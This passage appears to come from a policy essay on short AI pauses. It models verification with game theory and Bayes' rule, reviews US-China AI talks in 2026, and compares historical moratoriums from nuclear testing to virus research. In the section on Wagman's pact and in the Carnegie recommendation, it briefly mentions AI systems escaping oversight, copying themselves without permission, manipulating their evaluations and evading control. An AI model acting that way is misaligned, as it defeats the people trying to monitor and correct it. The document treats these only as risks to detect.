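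The machinery could also outlast its purpose without anyone planning it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the halt they propose might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and a consensus that the methods work. These conditions are sensible, but the people who judge whether they are met might include officials whose jobs depend on the halt.

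The usual reply is that a permanent halt would be very hard to maintain and AI development would probably restart, because AI is valuable, governments distrust one another, and evasion gets easier as algorithms improve. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 dialogue, an opponent of pausing makes a similar prediction, doubting that limits on training could hold for more than three or four years. The same speaker also thinks that politics would make it "virtually impossible" to end a pause. Both could be true if the ban stayed in law while secret projects violated it.

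So the reply answers the fear of an endless halt better than the fear of misused power, because development can resume while the registry, the inspectors and the emergency powers remain. Recent chip controls are a mixed precedent, since the United States gave up powers it had claimed, but slowly, and replaced some of them with others. It issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster. It formally rescinded most of the scheme only 18 months later, in November 2026, in the same rule that imposed the new controls on remote use.

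A fixed end date makes a short pause less threatening than an open-ended halt, but supporters of the capacity argument cannot rely on this too heavily, because they want the capacity to outlast the pause. The best compromise is probably to keep the records, equipment and trained staff but let the power to stop AI development expire, so that legislatures would have to vote for it again. That would delay a later halt, perhaps by weeks, but would still leave governments with an unusually detailed picture of who has AI chips and how they use them.

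## What a kept pause tells rivals about each other

Supporters of a short pause expect it to leave a record of kept promises, as well as registries and trained inspectors. A government that has seen its rival honour one agreement may be more willing to sign a longer one, which would raise *s*, the chance that governments seek a long halt when they need one. The size of the increase depends on why the rival kept the pause and how well anyone could see that it did.

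### Why restraint can last

Suppose two countries each choose between pausing and racing. If both pause, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because the race is dangerous. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

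The two countries can do better if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Each can pause for as long as the other does, and race from then on if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats for one round gains 2 (5 instead of 3) but risks losing 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another, and let *d* be the chance that the other side notices a round of cheating. The average number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so cheating does not pay when

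2*d* × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

If the other side always notices cheating, a 50% chance of another round is enough to sustain the pause. If the chance of noticing it, *d*, is only 0.36, as it was for one monthly round of visits in the earlier example of 100 sites, the chance of another round has to be about 74%. If nobody can detect cheating at all, even the prospect of a very long future together will not deter it. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but in general, the harder cheating is to detect, the more each side must stand to lose later for the pause to hold.

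A known final round weakens the incentive to keep a pause. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both countries race in it. Both can foresee this, so in the round before they have no future cooperation to protect and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Two countries that pause for six months still have reasons to comply even as the end date approaches. They have trade and diplomacy to protect afterwards, and perhaps a second pause to negotiate. A country that waits until the final weeks to cheat also gains only a few weeks' head start.

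An insincere government might keep a short pause so that its rivals would trust it later, when cheating would be worth more. That would help the pause hold, but it makes a kept pause harder to interpret.

### Reading a rival's compliance

A government can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much a kept pause should change its view of a rival. In this example, a sincere rival is one that would keep a long halt, and an insincere rival is one that would cheat once the stakes were high enough. The government starts with no idea which it faces, so it puts the probability of sincerity at 0.5. A sincere rival appears to comply with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because meters can be faulty and companies can disobey their own government.

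An insincere rival may also appear to comply, either because a short pause is cheap to keep or because cheating is easy to hide. If it does so with probability 0.80, then after a pause with no visible breach the probability that the rival is sincere is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The government has learned almost nothing from six months of good behaviour. If inspection cuts the 0.80 to 0.30, the same calculation gives 0.76. The government would need seven loosely checked pauses to learn as much as it would from one inspected pause, even if each were independent evidence.

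The 0.80 combines insincere rivals that actually pause with those that cheat undetected. Inspection exposes only the cheaters. The table varies the two parts separately and ignores false alarms for insincere rivals.

| Chance that an insincere rival really pauses | Chance that its cheating goes unnoticed | Chance that it appears to comply | Probability of sincerity after a kept pause |
|---|---|---|---|
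| 20% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 33% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.58 |

In the last row, inspection is perfect, but the government still learns little because most insincere rivals were willing to pause anyway. A government would reveal more about its intentions by keeping a ban that also covered everyday experiments than by keeping one on final training runs alone, because developers would have to give up more. A kept pause is more informative the more the rival gave up to keep it and the better others could verify it.

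Better inspection also makes a bad result more likely. Before the pause begins, the government in the example puts the chance of seeing an apparent breach at 12.5% under the loose checks and 37.5% under the strict ones. A breach would lower its estimate of the rival's sincerity to 0.20 or 0.07, respectively. Averaged over good and bad results, the estimate stays at 0.5 in both cases. A government can therefore expect a pause to teach it more about its rival, but can't count on trusting the rival more afterward.

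A country that knows its own intentions are good has a reason to invite inspectors in. On average, the strict checks would raise its rival's estimate of the probability that its intentions are good from 0.5 to about 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the loose ones.

Inspection also deters cheating. An insincere rival that expects to be caught may comply, and others then learn nothing about its intentions from its compliance. They do learn that it keeps an agreement under inspection, which may be more useful to know for a long halt with the same inspectors.

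### Contacts between the United States and China in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to make promises to each other about AI, though none involves stopping its development. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that their last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024. That November they reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed using it as the basis for a wider military dialogue.

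Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington was slower to confirm it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks began, notes that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit while the American side had issued no matching statement.

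By September both governments were publishing nearly the same text. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials had talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

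Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet beside the Chinese version, which differs mainly in calling the technology AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also lists the incident channel and the dialogue, which has its next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

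The incident channel is a kind of hotline. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

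Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

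These promises are progress after two years of silence, but by the reasoning above they reveal little about either side, because either government could keep them without changing much of what it does, and the other has no way to check. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, so neither rival has any restraint to observe yet.

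The hotline could become more informative than the rest. A few calls in which a government told its rival about embarrassing failures in its own models, which it would rather have kept to itself, would be better evidence of good faith than a year of meetings. A lack of calls would prove nothing, since there may have been no incidents.

### A joint paper on verification

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, twelve American, Chinese and European authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on precedents from past cooperation to examine how the two countries might check each other's AI commitments, and what those checks could and could not do. It covers shared safety commitments in general, which would include a pause.

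The first step they discuss is to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. "No declared site ran a training job above 10²⁵ FLOP between March and August" is much closer to a checkable claim than "We have stopped dangerous AI development", although inspectors would still have to agree on what counts as a single job.

Shih and colleagues then describe three complementary ways to verify a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These probably roughly match the methods described earlier: inspectors and interviews, re-running declared work, and meters or secure chips. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

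According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements that both countries accept may take time because they need more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and companies. Still, the author list is encouraging because it suggests that experts on both sides can discuss what would count as evidence before their governments have agreed on anything to verify. It is unclear whether those governments would let anyone collect that evidence.

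### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks a workable AI pact should assume that Washington and Beijing will go on distrusting each other. Her proposal, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is based on the idea that a side's sincerity hardly matters if it complies only because it would lose too much by cheating.

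In her view, the two governments are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but both would lose if AI systems escaped oversight, copied themselves without permission or enabled catastrophic biological or cyber attacks. They could agree in advance on warning signs of these capabilities, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. If the signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. She considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

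Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect and punished heavily enough, for instance through sanctions, that compliance is the sensible choice. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) argues that verification could let both countries pace AI without naive trust, and points to the nuclear agreements that verification made possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes verification central because its parties don't trust each other.

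This approach fits the repeated game well. The condition *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*) depends on the chance of detection and the prospect of further rounds, not on anyone's character. On this view, the main thing to learn from a short pause is how often inspectors catch cheating, which the parties could measure by staging test breaches.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, several of Wagman's warning signs appear inside companies, where outsiders see least, so her pact might need more intrusive checks than a simple ban on large training runs. Wagman says that embedded evaluators would address the problem within a lab but not between rival states. Second, the reward for cheating can change. If AI became valuable enough to raise the racer's payoff from 5 to 9, cheating for one round would gain 6 instead of 2. Even with certain detection, the chance of another round would then have to be at least 75%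 to deter cheating. A long halt leaves much more time for such a change than a six-month pause does.

### Would either side let inspectors in?

Sceptics doubt that either government would allow the checks all this depends on. The Asia Society warns that competition over chips, military uses and leadership in AI leaves the dialogue vulnerable to disputes about access, verification and relative advantage.

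Recent statements give the sceptics some support. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent, in the interview after Shenzhen, said American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither government has publicly offered to open its data centres.

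A country that refused inspectors might still be sincere about pausing, since sincere governments also have secrets to protect. Suppose a sincere government would admit inspectors with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. A refusal then lowers the estimate of sincerity only from 0.5 to 0.4, while acceptance raises it to 0.8 before any inspection takes place. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, rivals would learn much of what a pause could reveal about each other while they were still negotiating its terms.

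The parties could also settle for less. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited, strategic sharing of emerging threats and of ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading control. This would be much easier to accept and might make both countries' models safer, but it would not show whether either had stopped training. Power meters and chip counts would give better evidence of that without exposing code. If they cut an insincere rival's chance of appearing to comply from 0.80 to 0.55, a kept pause would raise the estimate of sincerity to 0.63. This gain would be useful but probably not enough by itself to persuade a cautious government to accept a halt lasting years.

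The sceptics are probably right about full access to rival laboratories in the near future. They are less clearly right about meters and counts, and governments might not hold the same view after a serious AI accident. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The agreements of 2026 support her on that point, but nobody has yet asked either government for anything it would find hard to give.

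### When a pause breaks or ends in dispute

Later talks would start from a worse position if the pause appeared to fail. In the example, an apparent breach lowers the estimate of the rival's sincerity to 0.20 or less. Officials who had argued for the pause would lose influence to those who had warned against it. The next negotiators would want more intrusive inspections, and the other side would be less willing to allow them.

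Some of these apparent breaches would be mistakes. It is hard to keep the risk of falsely accusing a sincere rival at least once down to 5%. Inspectors who visit 20 sites a month for six months make 120 visits, so they would have to make no more than about one false accusation in every 2,300 visits. An error rate of one in a thousand would raise the risk to 11%.

A false accusation also damages trust in the other direction. The accused government knows it has complied, and may conclude that its rival invented the charge as an excuse to resume training. If it thinks a sincere rival would make such a charge 5% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, its estimate of the probability that the rival is sincere also falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A single faulty meter could leave two sincere governments each thinking the other is probably insincere.

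The rule that one apparent breach restarts the race for good works badly when the evidence is this unreliable. A limited response, followed by a return to the pause, lets an agreement survive a mistake, although it also gives a real cheat another chance. The parties would do better to investigate privately before accusing anyone, and they could start by asking about an odd reading over the incident hotline. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think tank's proposal modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea, includes consultation and review after an incident. The dialogue would include technical officials and industry representatives, who are more likely than diplomats to recognise a broken sensor.

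A clear breach might do less lasting harm than an unresolved dispute. If inspectors caught a secret training run and both sides accepted the evidence, trust between the two governments would collapse, but confidence in the inspections would rise. They might still reach an agreement of Wagman's kind, which relies on detection. If they never settled whether there had been a breach, they would doubt the inspections as well as each other, and a later agreement would have very little basis.

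## Earlier moratoriums and what they left behind

Governments and scientists have temporarily stopped dangerous work several times since the 1950s. If a pause forces people to build the means of verifying and enforcing a longer halt, those pauses should have produced monitoring or rules that would otherwise have come much later or not at all. This is hard to judge because a halt usually comes from the same talks and public alarm that lead to monitoring. Six halts, four involving nuclear weapons and two in biology, are documented well enough to attempt a judgment.

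### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their nuclear weapons in the open air, and the radioactive fallout made testing very unpopular. Other countries could detect the largest explosions from far away, but small underground ones looked much like earthquakes. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* recounts that in 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that secret testing was impossible and that a ban therefore needed no international control. President Eisenhower disagreed. Before agreeing to a joint halt, the two sides sent scientists to Geneva to work out what instruments could detect.

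The scientists met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western delegates first calculated that a system for one-kiloton explosions would need about 650 control posts, while the Soviet delegates proposed 100. The two sides settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which would identify about 90% of underground disturbances of five kilotons. Each post would need around 30 specialists, or about 5,000 for the whole network. For the underground part of this plan, the experts had seismic readings from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

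Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October. He would extend the halt a year at a time if the parties had a working inspection system and were making progress on wider arms control. The Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November, which could have ended the moratorium in its first week. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that these tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the halt for the time being.

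The three governments refrained from testing for almost three years, but they never built the control posts. In January 1959 American negotiators presented readings from further underground tests, which they had carried out just before the halt, and said that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Scientists from both sides met late that year to discuss the data and, as Barth shows, divided along national lines. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the Americans put the seismic magnitude at

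*M* = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y*,

and the Soviet scientists at

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*.

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton test the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year that could be confused with a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists expected only 3,000. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, add that US Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that the error wasn't discovered for several years.

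Even with an agreement, the posts would have taken years to build. A press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes a British plan from October 1960 to build them in stages. The first stage of 36 posts would have taken four years, though the planners hoped to have the basis of a working system within two.

The negotiators also disagreed about inspections. American officials at first wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union, enough to visit about a fifth of the seismic events there that instruments could not identify. They eventually came down to seven, but Bulganin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. If five of 100 unidentified events in a year were secret tests, inspectors who chose events at random and always recognised a test would have had a 68% chance of finding at least one with 20 visits, 31% with seven and 14% with three. Khrushchev's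 refusal to allow more visits did not prove that he planned to cheat, as he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The moratorium rested only on public statements, which grew weaker. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records American worries that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. Military leaders on both sides wanted to resume testing. The Soviet Union did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, and the United States followed about two weeks later. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two countries in 1961 and 1962.

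The United States and the Soviet Union still reached a treaty after the collapse. The Cuban missile crisis had increased their interest in a deal, and in July 1963 they and Britain negotiated one within ten days by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, where both sides thought their existing systems could detect a breach. It provides for no international verification, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*. Public concern about testing fell afterwards, while underground tests became routine.

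The main capacity these years produced was better seismology. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) dates VELA, the American detection programme, to September 1959, ten months into the moratorium, and puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes seismology before VELA as "relatively primitive". It traces the programme's seismic work to a panel that the president's science adviser appointed because of the test-ban talks.

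VELA also paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States did not tell host countries the network's full surveillance purpose. The network's team installed the first instrument in 1961 and had equipped 75 stations by 1964, so most of the network dates from after the moratorium.

The demand for this research came more from the talks than from the halt. The halt probably helped keep the talks going, but it also deprived seismologists of the explosions they needed to study. In March 1959 senior American officials even discussed offering joint underground tests to improve the detection system. The moratorium helped bring about VELA, but it produced none of the international inspection that the Geneva plan required.

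### The test moratoriums of the 1990s

Gorbachev tried to restart the process alone. The Acronym Institute dates his first moratorium from August 1985 to February 1987, during which the United States kept testing. He announced another in October 1991, and this time other countries followed. France stopped testing in April 1992, and that October President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law suspending American tests for nine months.

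The law also required a complete stop after September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. Until then, it allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems. In spring 1993 the Energy Department's staff asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15, and she called a meeting to hear the arguments. Von Hippel, an outside expert at the meeting, recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that one laboratory director said, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. President Clinton extended the moratorium that July without approving any of the tests.

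His administration then funded a substitute for testing. It guaranteed the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, part of which went on computer simulations and on plutonium experiments too small to start a chain reaction. Officials have used the results to certify that existing weapons still work. The substitute could not check what other countries were doing, but it made the halt much easier for the laboratories to accept. It was mostly a result of the halt, since the government would have had little reason to create it if testing had continued.

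The monitoring network began earlier, with a detection system that an international group of seismologists had worked on since 1976, through years when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods planned for a test-ban treaty. The group's third global trial ran continuously from January 1995, and a permanent data centre in Vienna took over in February 2000, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

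The moratoriums made a treaty politically possible before every country had stopped testing, and the treaty gave the seismologists' design a permanent organisation and a budget. *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2006), a chronology, shows that France tested until January 1996 and China until that July, while negotiators were still writing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September.

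The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 countries on a list ratify it, and Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that nine have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. A preparatory commission has built most of the monitoring system anyway. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of 321 stations and 14 of 16 laboratories as certified. The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

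This is good evidence that capacity can outlast a halt's uncertain legal position, which is the fourth premise of the argument for a short pause. But progress was slow and uneven. EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* says preparing the system was expected to take three years, but after 29 it was still incomplete. Sensors have been sending data for decades, while on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Until then, inspectors can only hold exercises, and the last full-scale one before the exercise planned for Namibia in 2026 was in 2014.

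The willingness to refrain from testing also lasted, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* explains that the 1992 law's ban on U.S. tests ends if a foreign country tests after September 1996. India tested in May 1998, but von Hippel wrote in 2019 that no nuclear-armed country was conducting explosive tests.

### Iran's six-month deal

Iran's interim nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for a short AI pause. Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, concluded the Joint Plan of Action on 24 November 2013. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for a renewable six-month term. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, agreed to dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and froze the expansion of its main nuclear sites. In return, it received limited sanctions relief.

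Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already visited Iran's declared sites under an agreement from the 1970s, and they had cameras and seals in place. The interim deal gave them daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. It also let them into uranium mines and mills, and into the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA estimated that the extra work would cost about €6 million for the first six months. The cost was low because the agency already had trained inspectors, laboratories and years of records on Iran.

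Iran finished diluting and converting the 20% stock by July 2014, but the negotiators had not yet completed the final agreement. They extended the interim deal several times and reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015, almost 18 months after the six-month term began. The new agreement provided for 20 years of monitoring for centrifuge production and 25 years for uranium concentrate.

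Some of this came directly from the pause. It gave inspectors practice at the daily visits and their first regular access to the workshops. Most of the political will existed before the pause. Sanctions had badly damaged Iran's economy, American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman, and Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, who favoured negotiation, in June 2013. But the pause did keep Iran from improving its position during the talks, which made it safer for the other side to keep negotiating.

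The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, ended the extra monitoring in February 2021 and had 27 IAEA cameras removed in June 2022. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Reinstalling the cameras could not by itself restore that record, because nobody had independently observed what Iran produced in between. A chip registry that lapsed for a year would have the same problem.

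The United States left the agreement, so better inspections in Iran would not have saved it. In the simple model, *q* was high and *s* fell after an American election.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

When the IAEA started inspections in North Korea in 1992, its chemical samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it had declared. After a crisis that came close to war, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze a working reactor, a fuel plant and a plutonium-separation plant at Yongbyon, along with two larger reactors still under construction. The United States promised fuel oil and help in obtaining two modern power reactors. The freeze had no fixed end date and lasted about eight years.

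Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout, and American technicians helped seal about 8,000 spent fuel rods in canisters. The monitoring worked at the sites it covered. As far as outsiders know, North Korea separated no plutonium there during the freeze, and it never completed the two larger reactors.

Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The inspectors at Yongbyon had no general right to search the rest of the country, and the Framework did not require North Korea to account fully for its past nuclear work until the power-reactor project was well advanced. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments soon stopped. That December, North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors.

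North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon that it had not declared. A chip registry would also miss undeclared sites.

The freeze also left the spent fuel rods in North Korea, so the government could start extracting plutonium from them soon after the inspectors had gone. A newly trained model left on its developer's servers would pose the same problem.

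### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists have paused research with far less verification and enforcement. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. Nobody inspected laboratories, and the field was small. Many of its researchers knew one another, and most depended on public grants. Historians have found no clear case of a scientist who defied the request.

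About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, banned some experiments and required weakened bacteria for others. Universities had to set up biosafety committees, which still exist.

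In this case the pause probably sped up the rules. Berg's letter asked NIH for an advisory committee and guidelines, and the agency created the committee that October. NIH might have created it without the moratorium, but biologists would have had less reason to hurry. They were eager to resume their experiments, and could do so by agreeing on precautions.

NIH had limited power to enforce its guidelines. It could withdraw its grants, but it had no similar power over private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as experience made the feared dangers look less likely.

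### Risky virus research, 2014 to 2017

Leading flu researchers announced a similar voluntary pause in January 2012, after two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The pause on such experiments was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

The US government imposed a broader pause on 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. Officials set no end date but said the pause would last until they had a new policy. NIH soon exempted some projects that it considered important for public health.

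During the pause, a federal advisory board studied the problem, a contractor prepared a long assessment of risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two public meetings. The Department of Health and Human Services published its new review system on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months. Under this system, a panel of officials examined the most worrying proposals before the department decided whether to fund them.

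The department had already introduced a narrower review for some H5N1 experiments in 2013, and the pause extended that idea. The three-year pause produced a review procedure but no inspectorate, and the system it left behind was fairly weak. The panel considered only a handful of projects in its first five years and had no authority over privately funded work. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the framework fell short of effective oversight. President Trump ordered another funding pause and a replacement policy in May 2025.

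### What the more successful halts had in common

| Halt | What stopped | Checking beforehand | Built during the halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, November 1958 to September 1961 | All American, Soviet and British tests | National detection of larger explosions | Detection research, but no control posts | Soviet resumption, then a partial ban in 1963 |
| Nuclear tests, from October 1991 | Soviet and then Russian tests, followed by French and American ones | National detection and international trials | A substitute for testing, and the start of a global network | A treaty in 1996, still not in force, with 91% of its network certified |
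| Iran, from January 2014 | Higher enrichment and expansion of nuclear sites | Regular IAEA inspections | Daily visits and access to workshops | The 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018 |
| North Korea, October 1994 to December 2002 | Plutonium work at declared sites | IAEA inspections from 1992 | Permanent monitoring at Yongbyon | Secret enrichment, expulsion of inspectors and a bomb |
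| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to June 1976 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | None beyond scientists' knowledge of one another | NIH guidelines and local committees | Lasting oversight with gradually looser rules |
| Virus research, October 2014 to December 2017 | New federal funding for certain experiments | Review of grant applications | A federal review panel | Weak oversight and another pause in 2025 |

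The nuclear test moratoriums of the 1990s, the Iranian deal and the moratorium on recombinant DNA left the most behind. In each case, an existing organisation or expert group could start work at once. Seismologists had spent nearly two decades designing a monitoring network, the IAEA had inspectors, and NIH had grants it could withhold. In the test-ban talks that began in 1958, negotiators had to create a control organisation from nothing, and they never agreed on who would run it.

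The people who paused also stood to gain from the step that followed. Biologists got their experiments back, the weapons laboratories kept their budgets, and Iran expected more relief from sanctions. By contrast, the next step after the 1958 nuclear test moratorium was to admit foreign inspectors, which Soviet leaders regarded as a loss. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but an AI pause would be more likely to leave something lasting if companies and governments had a reason to want inspections.

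None of these halts ended on schedule, usually because the work that had to be finished first took longer than planned. The one-year halt that the United States offered in 1958 lasted almost three years, the nine-month halt of 1992 has lasted decades, Iran's six-month halt lasted 18 months, and the flu researchers' 60-day halt lasted a year. This supports the worry that a short AI pause would drag on. It also suggests that six months is too little time to build a verification system unless most of the preparation has already happened.

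AI would leave less room for such delays. The British planners of 1960 could allow four years for the first control posts, but breakout time in AI could shrink to a fraction of its original length within one year. The nuclear powers also controlled their own weapons programmes, and Clinton could make up for the end of testing with a guaranteed budget. Frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies, whose investors expect far more than a government grant. A threat to withdraw funding, like NIH's, would have little effect on these companies.

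The largest difference between a nuclear test ban and an AI pause is what outsiders can detect. A seismograph in one country can record an explosion in another, so after 1963 each side could rely mainly on its own instruments. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad, so an AI pause would need, from the first day, something like the access that inspectors had in Iran. Iran granted that access because it badly wanted relief from sanctions. The United States could ease chip controls in return for inspections in China, but China has no obvious equivalent to offer in return for inspections of American companies.

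## How a successful short pause can breed complacency

A short pause that goes well could make a long halt less likely. If six months pass without a breach or an accident, voters and governments may conclude that the danger was exaggerated or that somebody has dealt with it. Complacency here means losing the will to act further because the first step seems to have worked. In the simple model, it mainly lowers *s*, governments' will to seek a long halt, though it can also lower *q*, their capacity to enforce one.

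The complacency objection concerns people who worry less even though the danger is about as great as before. If researchers used the pause to make AI much safer, governments would have a good reason to worry less, and that would not be complacency.

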